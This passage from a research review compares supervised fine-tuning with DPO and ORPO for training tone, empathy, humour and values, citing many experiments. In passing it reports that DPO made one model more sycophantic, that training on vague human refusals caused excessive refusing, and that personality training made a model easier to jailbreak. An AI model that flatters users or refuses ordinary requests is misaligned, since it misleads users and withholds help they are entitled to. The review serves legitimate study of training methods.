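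Shaikh and colleagues tested this with 16 people who wanted help with emails. Each provided four demonstrations, often by editing a GPT-4 draft, and later chose between unlabelled emails from different methods. DITTO, applied to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, won 68.8% of its comparisons, while SFT on the same demonstrations won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the demonstrations in its prompt and slightly fewer, 46.9%, with prompts that participants wrote and refined themselves. This suggests that people find it easier to show their style than to describe it.

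One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of the model's emails according to personal taste. DPO on pairs from the original model brought no improvement, apparently because neither email in a pair resembled what the researcher wanted. Pairs from a model first trained on the four demonstrations were more useful, but even 500 of them didn't quite match DITTO. Most people would much rather write four emails than judge 500 pairs, which reverses the usual assumption that comparisons take less effort than demonstrations. But this result comes from one person, and it might not hold for a comic story or anything else that few people can write well.

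The 13-point lead over SFT is evidence for training on a contrast, but not for collecting comparisons from people, because both methods used the same four demonstrations and nobody labelled any pairs. Part of the lead probably came from updating the rejected responses during training. In a test on emails and blog posts by known authors, judged by GPT-4, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when Shaikh and colleagues generated all the rejected responses at the start.

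## What the rejected answer adds, and how pairs are built

DITTO's lead over SFT suggests that a contrast with rejected answers can help, but two studies seem to disagree about how much. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a gap in quality between two answers can improve a model even if both are poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the result depends mostly on how good the chosen answers are.

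### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues removed all responses from UltraFeedback that were written by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, probably because the model learned to imitate weaker ones. DPO on the same chosen responses paired with rejected ones raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

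A second experiment used bold headings, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels swapped lowered the average to 1.1. The original pairs taught the model to write more headings but did not show how many were enough. A company that always marks the slightly warmer reply as chosen could similarly end up with a gushing assistant.

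Geng and colleagues also tried this on a realistic scale with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished SFT. Its developers' preference data contained answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and labelling it with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one as rejected, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0.

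Across 21 datasets made from pairs of Qwen models, scores rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on two datasets made the model worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model had written the chosen answers and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters had written the rejected ones, so even the rejected answers were probably much better than those of the model being trained. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training, a harmful case of likelihood displacement.

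### Better chosen answers

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses and used a reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied one side of the pair at a time and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The table also includes the result for the small Qwen models.

| Study | Training | Win rate |
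|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | None | 12.7 |
| Pan and colleagues | DPO, low over worst | 25.8 |
| Pan and colleagues | DPO, best over high | 33.6 |
| Pan and colleagues | DPO, best over worst | 36.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | SFT on the best responses | 35.8 |
| Geng and colleagues | DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, whereas changing the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. In another set of comparisons, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and widened the quality gap between them and the rejected responses, which added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better chosen responses while keeping roughly the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

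SFT on the best responses alone achieved 97% of DPO's improvement. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, it achieved 73%. DPO also did better on tests of truthfulness and of following precise instructions. But on AlpacaEval 2, the most open-ended of the tests, the rejected responses added little once the chosen ones were good.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Pan and colleagues' low-over-worst pairs doubled the model's win rate, which supports Geng and colleagues. The Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers for Geng and colleagues had a win rate of only 17.8, about half that of the model trained on those answers, so imitation can't explain the gain. A developer with excellent answers can apparently get most of the benefit by imitating them, while one with only mediocre answers needs to pair them with worse ones.

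### A formula that fits both results

Write q⁺(y|x) for the share of chosen responses to prompt x that are y, and q⁻(y|x) for the same share among rejected responses. Pan and colleagues proved that if the two responses in a pair are independent of each other, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [q⁺(y|x) / q⁻(y|x)]^(1/β)

Suppose a model uses emojis in half its replies, and the training data has emojis in 30% of chosen replies and 20% of rejected ones, with no other differences between them. SFT on the chosen replies would reduce the model's emoji use to 30%. DPO with β = 1 would raise it to 63%, because emojis are more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would use emojis 99.5% of the time. This is a simplified version of the bold-heading result, although real training usually stops before the optimum.

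The quality of the chosen responses affects the best policy through the same formula. If the reference model generated the rejected responses and β is 1, then π_ref and q⁻ cancel. The best policy then generates each response as often as it appears among the chosen ones, exactly as it would under SFT.

Something similar happens when the developer keeps the chosen responses fixed and takes the rejected ones from the current policy throughout training. The gradient of log π averages to zero over a policy's own samples. When β is small, pushing those samples down therefore has little net effect, leaving mostly the SFT gradient on the chosen responses. When Pan and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback, DPO won 37.6% of comparisons and SFT 35.8%. DITTO's much larger lead was measured with only four demonstrations per person, which SFT can quickly memorise, so the approximation may not hold there.

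A gain after DPO doesn't prove that the model learned the labelled difference. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to maths problems. Its accuracy rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong. Accuracy also rose by at least 0.8 percentage points when both solutions were wrong, and even when the chosen one was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learned was about the quality of the reasoning, which can vary independently of the final answer.

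### When the rejected answer is redundant

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compared SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT, 89.46% with DPO and 90.05% with both. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be noise.

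The similarity isn't surprising, because with only two possible labels the rejected answer adds no information; if "yes" is right, "no" must be wrong. The two losses are also almost the same here. If the model gives the right label a score of s⁺ and the wrong one a score of s⁻, the SFT loss is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻). Feng and Yang's version of the DPO loss, which has no reference model, is −log σ(β(s⁺ − s⁻)). This equals the SFT loss when β is 1, and they used a β of 0.2.

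In their other task, which was closer to a subjective target, the model read the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and wrote the rest. For DPO, Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen response and the model's was the rejected one. DPO after SFT improved the overlap with Shakespeare's text by at most 0.28 points out of 100, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. But they had only 65 to 325 pairs and a very weak model, and overlap with the original is a poor measure of a new sonnet's quality.

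### A pair teaches every difference

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel. The rejected reply is "Check the tracking page." The chosen reply greets her by name, apologises, gives a delivery date and ends with two emojis. The developer wants to teach warmth, but the chosen reply is also longer, more informative and uses emojis. A model can lower the DPO loss by learning any of these differences, and warmth may not be the easiest to learn.

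Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how informative such a feature is. If it appears in a share p⁺ of the chosen responses and p⁻ of the rejected ones, and the two are independent, then someone who looked at nothing else could identify the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ × |p⁺ − p⁻|

If 90% of the friendly replies and none of the blunt ones contain emojis, checking for emojis alone is enough to tell the two apart with 95% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two sources doesn't help, because the share of replies with emojis stays the same in each. OpenAI's Good Vibes Corp data has this problem, since one instruction produced every chosen reply and another produced every rejected one.

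Curci and colleagues tested the consequences by changing the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The original data contained responses from many models, ranked by an LLM judge, and raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. They kept the prompts but took all the chosen responses from one model and all the rejected ones from a smaller model of the same family. The benchmark score then fell by a mean of 0.14 points across several such pairs of models. They attribute this to the model learning stylistic habits that distinguished the two sources. Using more source models, still without a judge, recovered some of the lost performance for most of the models they trained.

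This conflicts with the success of the Qwen pairs in Geng and colleagues' work, which also included a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The studies used different source models and mostly trained smaller or older models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. None of the benchmarks measured tone, where the danger is probably greater because a stylistic habit can be mistaken for success. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO on pairs from one large and one small model, possibly because training picked up an unwanted difference between their answers.

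### Length bias

Length is the most studied unwanted difference. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens for one with 8 billion. Some of the added length may be useful, since people sometimes prefer a longer answer for good reason. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer without being better on the criteria that matter for safety.

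LLM judges can add to the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave them 50 pairs in which one answer was the other padded with elaboration but no new facts. Three of the judges tended to prefer the padded answer. The same judges could also recognise useful content, since they picked a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time on a separate set of pairs.

The bias can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths problems. An older, DeBERTa-based model preferred the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was verbose but only 49.5% when it was concise. For a newer 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%, so it leaned towards short answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed data in which chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same average length, 956 and 940 characters.

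Correcting for length in the loss can go too far. In the *BA-DPO* experiments, one such correction, R-DPO, removed 77% to 89% of the extra tokens, but the model then favoured the shorter response in pairs that differed in length. Fixing the data is often simpler, at least when the developer writes or generates it.

### Building pairs around one quality

For the late parcel, a cleaner pair could look like this:

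- **Chosen:** "I'm so sorry about the wait. Your parcel should be with you on Thursday."
- **Rejected:** "The parcel is delayed. Our records show that delivery should take place on Thursday."

Both replies have 14 words, contain the same facts and use no emojis. The main difference left is how they address the customer. A developer could build a dataset of such pairs as follows:

1. List the features that might stand in for warmth and that a program can measure, such as length, emojis, exclamation marks and greetings.
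2. Draft the facts of each reply once, then write a warm and a cold version of that draft.
3. Vary the other features independently of warmth. In some pairs the warm reply should be shorter, and in others the cold reply should have the emojis.
4. Ask people or an LLM judge whether the chosen reply is really warmer and equally accurate.
5. Calculate how accurately each listed feature alone identifies the chosen reply, and change the pairs until the figure is close to 50%.

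The last check should cover each type of request separately. If the warm replies are longer for complaints but shorter for refunds, the differences can cancel out in the overall average. But the model can still learn a different length-based shortcut for each type of request, as Curci and colleagues point out.

Making the two replies nearly identical is a mistake, because very similar pairs carry a higher risk of likelihood displacement. The replies can instead differ a lot in irrelevant features, as long as those differences don't consistently match the labels. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) explains that very easy pairs contribute almost nothing once the model separates the two responses by a wide margin. Pairs with four-word replies to customers probably reach that point early in training.

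Sometimes length is the target. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025) favoured the model's longer outputs when selecting rejected responses, with the aim of reducing repetition.

### The model's own samples or a teacher's

For DPO, developers often sample both responses from the SFT model they are about to train. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) did this to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find security flaws in code. The SFT model wrote eight answers to each question, and an LLM judge sorted them into right and wrong. The rejected answers were the model's own mistakes. Both the right and wrong answers were also reasonably likely under the reference model, and DPO's log-ratios are most reliable for such answers.

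ORPO pairs more often come from a stronger model, called a teacher. Most of ORPO's loss is SFT on the chosen response, and a model learns little from imitating what it already writes. A teacher can provide answers that the model can't yet produce. ORPO also has no reference model, so its loss doesn't depend on whether the starting model would have given those answers a low probability.

The same study shows that DPO relies more on the SFT stage than ORPO does. The researchers started both methods from SFT models trained for one to five passes through the data. Going from one pass to five improved DPO's main score by 34.9% and ORPO's by 14.5%. ORPO was ahead after one pass and DPO after five. Finding security flaws is not a subjective task, but the difference should also appear when training for tone, because DPO has no SFT term to make up for a weak start.

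Developers can also combine sources. When Pan and colleagues added 10% of on-policy data to pairs whose chosen responses were excellent, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen responses were poor, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7.

Wherever the responses come from, each pair needs a label saying which one is better. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked the labels in five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the fifth, which consisted of programming tasks. Some of the disagreements are probably errors by the reward model, and others involve two almost equally good responses. Pairs can also be labelled without a judge, by assuming that the larger model's answer is better. Geng and colleagues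 found that GPT-4o agreed with this rule 80.5% of the time, a similar figure.

### Expert answers against model failures

Pairing a person's answer with the model's own attempt provides a good chosen answer and a rejected answer that is a real failure. But the two answers also differ in every other way that the person's writing differs from the model's.

Li and colleagues saw excessive refusing and forgetting when they trained Bilibili's chat model on human-written refusals paired with the SFT model's own responses. They attribute both problems to the low probability of the human texts under the SFT model. Training on refusals generated by the model itself avoided them. They don't report refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

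The example they print suggests vagueness as another possible cause. When the prompt asks how to create a harmful computer virus, the human-written refusal reads "I cannot answer this question for now" and invites the user to ask something else. The model's own refusal states that it can't give guidance on creating computer viruses. The human text would fit any question, even a harmless one, so a model trained to prefer it could easily start using it everywhere. To find out whether improbability or vagueness caused the damage, the team would have needed human refusals that addressed the request.

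Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked on a similar problem with personal writing style in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama 2 7B on users' own texts with SFT, then applied DPO with the user's real text as the chosen response and a sample from the base model as the rejected one. The table shows the word overlap between the outputs and the user's real text (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1).

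| Task | SFT | DPO, user's text over base-model sample | DPO, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.367 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.327 | 0.496 |
| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.164 | 0.251 |
| Book reviews | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.383 |

DPO made the model worse on three of the four tasks. Jin and colleagues call this personalisation divergence, where the DPO loss improves while the writing becomes less like the user's. A base-model sample is easy to tell from a person's text, and after SFT the model had probably stopped making many of the base model's mistakes, so learning to avoid them helped little.

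The last column shows their remedy. They sampled ten responses per prompt from the SFT model, scored each by its overlap with the user's real text, and used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. As with Bilibili's refusals, training worked better when the model had written both responses. However, the researchers used the same kind of overlap score to select the pairs and to judge the results, which favours their method. Shared words are also only a rough measure of style.

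They also tried changing only the rejected responses. For book reviews, using other readers' real reviews raised ordinary DPO's score from 0.332 to 0.360. Because people had now written both texts in each pair, the model could no longer lower the loss just by learning to sound less like a machine.

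## Experiments comparing the methods on subjective behaviour

Few researchers have trained the same model with SFT and with DPO or ORPO and then measured empathy, humour or values. Some applied SFT and preference training separately to the same starting model. Others ran SFT first and measured what DPO added. As with InstructGPT, a gain from adding DPO is evidence only for using both methods, and part of that gain may come from training for longer.

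### Empathy in simulated therapy

The result most favourable to preference training comes from psychotherapy. Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy. This kind of therapy tries to change how patients relate to painful thoughts instead of getting rid of the thoughts. Much depends on the therapist's manner, and Tahir describes the task as a problem of style more than content. The experiment had five steps:

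1. A larger model, Mistral-Large, wrote 100 conversations, playing both therapist and patient. Another model checked the replies and sent weak ones back for revision.
2. Tahir rated the conversations and kept the best 50. Each had 25 turns, which gave 1,250 training examples.
3. He trained one copy of the Llama model with SFT and another with ORPO.
4. Each model, including the untrained one, held 150 sessions with simulated patients played by GPT-5 mini. All the models met the same patients.
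5. A copy of Mistral-Large, fine-tuned on human ratings, scored every session for empathy and for fidelity to the therapy.

The ORPO model scored 29.5 for fidelity, the untrained model 26.3 and the SFT model 22.1. Their empathy scores were 5.76, 5.45 and 4.72. Tahir also tested versions that wrote out their reasoning before each reply. The SFT model scored higher with reasoning, at 24.8 and 5.07, but still came last on both measures.

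About 70% of the difference in empathy between ORPO and SFT comes from SFT making the model less empathetic, and the rest from ORPO making it more so. The decline under SFT is odd because Tahir had selected the demonstrations for high empathy and fidelity. He suggests that, with so few examples, the SFT model learned surface details of the conversations. Its fidelity scores also varied more between sessions than the untrained model's (a standard deviation of 8.0 against 5.8), which would fit a model that did well in some sessions and badly in others. Tahir expects more varied data to narrow the gap by helping SFT more than ORPO.

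ORPO's success is also hard to explain. Most of its loss is normally SFT on the chosen response, so if SFT on these conversations did so much harm, ORPO with a small penalty should have done some too. The cause could be an unusually strong penalty, very informative rejected responses or a difference in training settings such as the learning rate. The paper doesn't describe how Tahir made the rejected responses. If they were drafts that the checking model had sent back, they would differ from the chosen ones mainly in therapeutic quality. If the untrained Llama model wrote them, they would also differ in length, vocabulary and any other way that a small model's writing differs from a large one's.

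Tahir argues that ORPO learned the therapeutic process while SFT imitated the content of the examples. This is a therapy-specific version of the claim that models learn a standard from comparisons. The experiment is consistent with that claim but doesn't test it, because the scores would also be explained by ORPO having better training settings than SFT. Empathy and fidelity are also nearly a single measure, since the same judge scored both and empathy had a correlation of 0.87 with one of the main components of fidelity. No person rated the trained models' sessions.

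### Emotion and personality

Work on emotional expression suggests the opposite. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO, prompting and vector injection as ways to make chat models express a chosen emotion, such as anger, guilt or joy. Vector injection adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs.

The researchers adapted their tests from experiments on human mood. In one, the model described how it felt. In others, it completed an ambiguous situation or invented a personal memory, and GPT-4o identified the emotion in the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expressed the intended emotion in 73.5% of these open-ended answers after SFT and in 57.8% after DPO. The DPO model also wrote less coherently, scoring 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.3 for the SFT model. More SFT strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly, whereas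 more DPO changed it unpredictably. Human annotators who rated a sample of the answers ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o.

The two models learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained the SFT model on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, and the DPO model on text by internet users, sorted by emotion. The SFT run also lasted 2,048 steps and the DPO run 128. They chose these as representative runs from a much larger set, so the result probably isn't due to a poor choice of settings, but the data could still account for the whole difference. A fairer test would train both models on the rewritten sentences, with the neutral originals as the rejected responses for DPO.

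Prompting beat both methods. A plain instruction to express the emotion worked in 74.6% to 77.5% of answers, and an instruction with examples in up to 87.3%. A developer who wants a familiar emotional tone may therefore not need to train the model, unless the instruction takes up too much of the prompt or stops working in long conversations.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tried to make the models more or less extraverted. Both SFT and DPO strongly changed the models' answers to a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The effects were weaker when the models responded to everyday situations and when a classifier judged personality from their writing style. The training data for personality consisted of statements that someone with or without a trait might make, so the models may have learned mostly to agree with such statements. There is little sign that DPO carried over to behaviour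 much better than SFT, as it should have if comparisons taught a general standard of extraversion and demonstrations taught only wording.

Training for personality also had side effects. For example, SFT towards neuroticism made the model easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety rules.

### Values written down by experts

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer in line with a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Under this framework, an answer should, for example, distinguish points on which scholars agree from points on which they legitimately differ. The framework doesn't prescribe one position on every question.

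Seven experts spent about a year building the data. They put questions to three models at a time and kept the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably. They then wrote a better answer, revised a model's answer or approved one unchanged, which produced 2,782 demonstrations. The researchers had already recorded the unacceptable answers, so they could pair them with good ones to get 5,386 preference pairs without a separate round of labelling.

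They trained three versions of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters:

- The baseline went through SFT and then DPO on general-purpose data.
- The demonstrations model had the same training, with the experts' demonstrations added to the SFT data.
- The full model had the demonstrations and also the experts' pairs, added to the DPO data.

The additions were small. The demonstrations made up about 0.1% of the SFT data, and the pairs about 3% of the preference data.

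Three senior scholars then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred the demonstrations model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. In the rest, they called a tie or rejected both answers. Adding the pairs made much less difference. They preferred the full model to the demonstrations model in 28.0% of judgements and the demonstrations model in 20.9%, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166).

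All three models had a general DPO stage, so the experiment measures what the experts' data added, not whether SFT is a better method than DPO. The demonstrations also had the advantage of coming first. In 91% of the pairs, an expert had written the chosen answer, and most of these answers were probably already in the SFT data, so the pairs mainly added the model answers that the experts had rejected. A fourth model, trained on the pairs without the demonstrations, would have shown whether the pairs alone could have the same effect.

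Length may explain part of the demonstrations model's lead. Its answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and the scholars tended to prefer longer answers. Some of the extra length was appropriate, because the framework requires context and an account of differing views. Length can't explain the result for the pairs, since the full model's answers were about as long as the demonstrations model's, averaging 335 words.

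The scholars also rarely agreed on individual questions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.183 for the demonstrations model against the baseline and only 0.036, barely above chance, for the full model against the demonstrations model. With so little agreement, the test could easily miss a modest benefit from the pairs. Results also varied by topic, with the demonstrations model winning 80.0% of judgements on one team's questions but only 33.3% on another's. All three judges had led the teams that wrote the training data, so their verdicts measure how well the model learned their framework, not what Muslims in general would think of it.

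In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during training on common public datasets. SFT generally established a model's values, and later preference training rarely changed them. However, when the researchers built synthetic pairs to control which values the responses expressed, different preference methods produced different results from the same data. Preference training can therefore affect values, but a pair can hardly teach a change in values if both responses express the same ones, and ordinary datasets probably contain many such pairs.

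### Jokes

Humour should be a good case for comparisons if jokes are easier to judge than to write. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two large language models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 news headlines and word pairs, in six comic personas such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B then ranked the jokes for each prompt by comparing them. Ajayi and Mitra trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on the top ten jokes per prompt. They continued training a copy of that model with DPO on 6,000 pairs, each with a chosen joke from the top five and a rejected joke from the bottom five.

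DPO made no measurable difference. On 400 new prompts, with Llama as the judge, the SFT model was rated 1,128 and the DPO model 1,124. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, the ratings were 1,132 and 1,138. If these work like ordinary Elo ratings, the higher-rated model would win about 51% of the time.

This result doesn't show that comparisons are useless for humour, because Llama's comparisons had already selected the top ten jokes used for SFT. Training on those jokes taught the model much of the information in the comparisons. Training against the worst jokes then added nothing, which is close to what Pan and colleagues found with general requests. Ajayi and Mitra also used ten different jokes per prompt, so their SFT model wasn't limited to imitating one answer.

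The choice of demonstrations mattered far more than the choice of method. When Ajayi and Mitra continued SFT on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, the model's rating fell from 1,084 to 653. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 8% of comparisons with the version from before this training. They attribute the drop to the difference between jokes written to be performed and jokes written to be read. An LLM judge may also underrate a comedian's material.

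The study's main weakness is its judging. Llama ranked the training jokes and also provided the ratings behind the main results, so a high rating partly means that a model learned Llama's preferences. Qwen is a more independent judge, although another Qwen model generated about half of the training jokes. In a small check, three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and their reported agreement was only 31.7%. Llama matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Nobody has shown that people would find the SFT and DPO models' jokes equally funny.

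*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 250 million ratings of captions submitted to *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon contest. It reported that RLHF and DPO had clear limitations on this task, and that GPT-4 and Claude wrote worse captions than the top human contestants. Those models are now long out of date, so the comparison with people is only of historical interest. But the findings on RLHF and DPO suggest that a huge supply of human preferences isn't enough by itself to make preference training work for humour.

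### Creative writing

DPO did better with the Bilibili chat model, raising its writing score by 0.124 out of 3. Li and colleagues call the model's knowledge "essentially unchanged", but its knowledge score fell by 0.095. That is more than twice the 0.040 rise on open-ended questions, which they count as an improvement. The test was small, so rises or falls of this size could be noise. The report came out in 2026, but its most recent references are from 2024, so the model probably dates from about then.

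Changes to the SFT stage had larger effects. In a separate internal evaluation, Li and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the SFT data, making up 40% of the tokens. The writing score rose from 1.893 to 2.243, almost three times the later gain from DPO, and the score for open-ended questions rose from 1.498 to 2.353. The scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions all fell. A developer could therefore trade factual ability for better writing within SFT alone. This also means that a comparison between DPO and a single SFT run may reflect the particular run more than SFT in general.

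In creative writing, variety matters as well as average quality. To encourage it, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the DPO and ORPO losses to give a training example more weight the more it differed from the other responses to the same prompt. If four of five good stories about a lighthouse end with a shipwreck and the fifth ends with a wedding, the fifth gets more weight.

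Both modified methods produced more varied writing with little loss of quality. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, produced writing about as varied as a set of human-written texts and about as good as GPT-4o's. Klypa and Cherednichenko's modified loss had a similar effect on SFT, so neither SFT nor preference training has a fixed effect on diversity.

### Two tasks with checkable answers

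If preference pairs have a special advantage for subjective targets, that advantage should shrink when a program can check the answer. Two recent studies let us examine this, and both include comparisons that the work on subjective behaviour mostly lacks.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, trained models to fill gaps in code. The chosen response was the line a developer had written, and the rejected one was a plausible error by a large model, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. SFT, DPO and ORPO all used the same 100,000 examples, but SFT ignored the rejected responses. On a test of such errors, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced exactly the right code 42.9% of the time before this training, 61.7% after SFT, 62.4% after ORPO and only 24.2% after DPO. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

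The rejected responses therefore added almost nothing to ORPO, and DPO made the model much worse. The DPO model did write past the end of the gap, which Erfanian and colleagues blame for its collapse. But when they cut each output to the correct number of lines, DPO's score rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%, so the extra text can't be the main reason for the low score on this test.

Likelihood displacement is a plausible alternative explanation. Many of the rejected responses differ from the chosen ones by a single name, and Razin and colleagues found that the effect is worst when the paired responses are very similar. ORPO's SFT term would explain why it was not affected. Testing this would require tracking the probability of the correct code during training.

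The same study suggests that the SFT model in the therapy experiment may have done worse than the untrained model because it had too little training data. With 5,000 examples, SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.9% to 18.7%. With 20,000 the score was 26.9%, still below the untrained model's, and with 50,000 it was 61.7%. Tahir had 1,250 examples. More data might not have helped his model in the same way, because therapy and code are very different and he updated only a small set of added weights, while Erfanian and colleagues updated the whole model.

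The other study concerns formal reasoning. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate problems into a logical language, run a solver program on them and answer from the result. For SFT, they used attempts that reached the right answer with a sound translation. For DPO, they paired these with failed attempts and with some that reached the right answer with weak formal support. Each model tried every problem four times, and they counted how often all four attempts were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figure was 64.1% before training, 89.2% after SFT and 91.7% after DPO was added.

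DPO therefore improved reliability on a task with definite answers, but Ganguly and colleagues also ran a control that most of the other studies lack. They gave one copy of the SFT model more SFT, using as much computation as the DPO stage. On five difficult tests, all four attempts were correct for 40.9% of problems after the original SFT, 43.9% after DPO and 44.0% after the extra SFT. Without this control, the whole gain in reliability would have looked like a benefit of preference pairs. DPO kept a small lead in single-attempt accuracy, at 60.3% against 59.1%.

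### The results side by side

DPO changed the results only slightly when it followed SFT, on both subjective and checkable tasks. The large differences, some favouring SFT and others favouring preference training, come from experiments that used the two as alternatives. The scales vary, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Behaviour and measure | Study | Baseline | SFT | Preference training | Judge |
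|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy, fidelity | Tahir | 26.3 | 22.1 | ORPO: 29.5 | LLM |
| Therapy, empathy | Tahir | 5.45 | 4.72 | ORPO: 5.76 | LLM |
| Intended emotion in open-ended answers | Banayeeanzade and colleagues | – | 73.5% | DPO, on different data: 57.8% | LLM |
| Islamic framework, wins after adding demonstrations | Sencar and colleagues | 14.4% | 51.3% | – | Three experts |
| Islamic framework, wins after adding pairs | Sencar and colleagues | – | 20.9% | SFT, then DPO: 28.0% | Three experts |
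| Jokes, rating | Ajayi and Mitra | – | 1,128 | SFT, then DPO: 1,124 | LLM |
| Writing, out of 3 | Li and colleagues | – | 2.469 | SFT, then DPO: 2.593 | Not stated |
| Code, exact matches (7B model) | Erfanian and colleagues | 42.9% | 61.7% | ORPO: 62.4%; DPO: 24.2% | Program |
| Formal reasoning, all four attempts correct (4B model) | Ganguly and colleagues | 64.1% | 89.2% | SFT, then DPO: 91.7% | Program |

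## When people disagree about which answer is better

The three scholars who judged the models trained on the Islamic framework rarely agreed on which answer was better. Some disagreement like this comes from mistakes, such as a careless click or a misread question, and some comes from differences in taste or values that would remain however carefully everyone worked.

Suppose 100 customers each compare a cheerful reply about a late parcel (A) with a formal one (B), and 70 choose A. They might all prefer A but each pick the wrong reply 30% of the time, or 70 might always prefer A while the other 30 always prefer B. Both cases produce the same labels, so SFT, DPO and a reward model would learn the same thing from either.

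Asking every customer a second time would tell the two cases apart. Careless customers would repeat their first choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while customers with settled tastes would always repeat it. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so you can't even tell from that label that 30% of people would have chosen differently.

### Where disagreement comes from

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, mostly to open-ended requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even without counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

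The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have more than one. The most common were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
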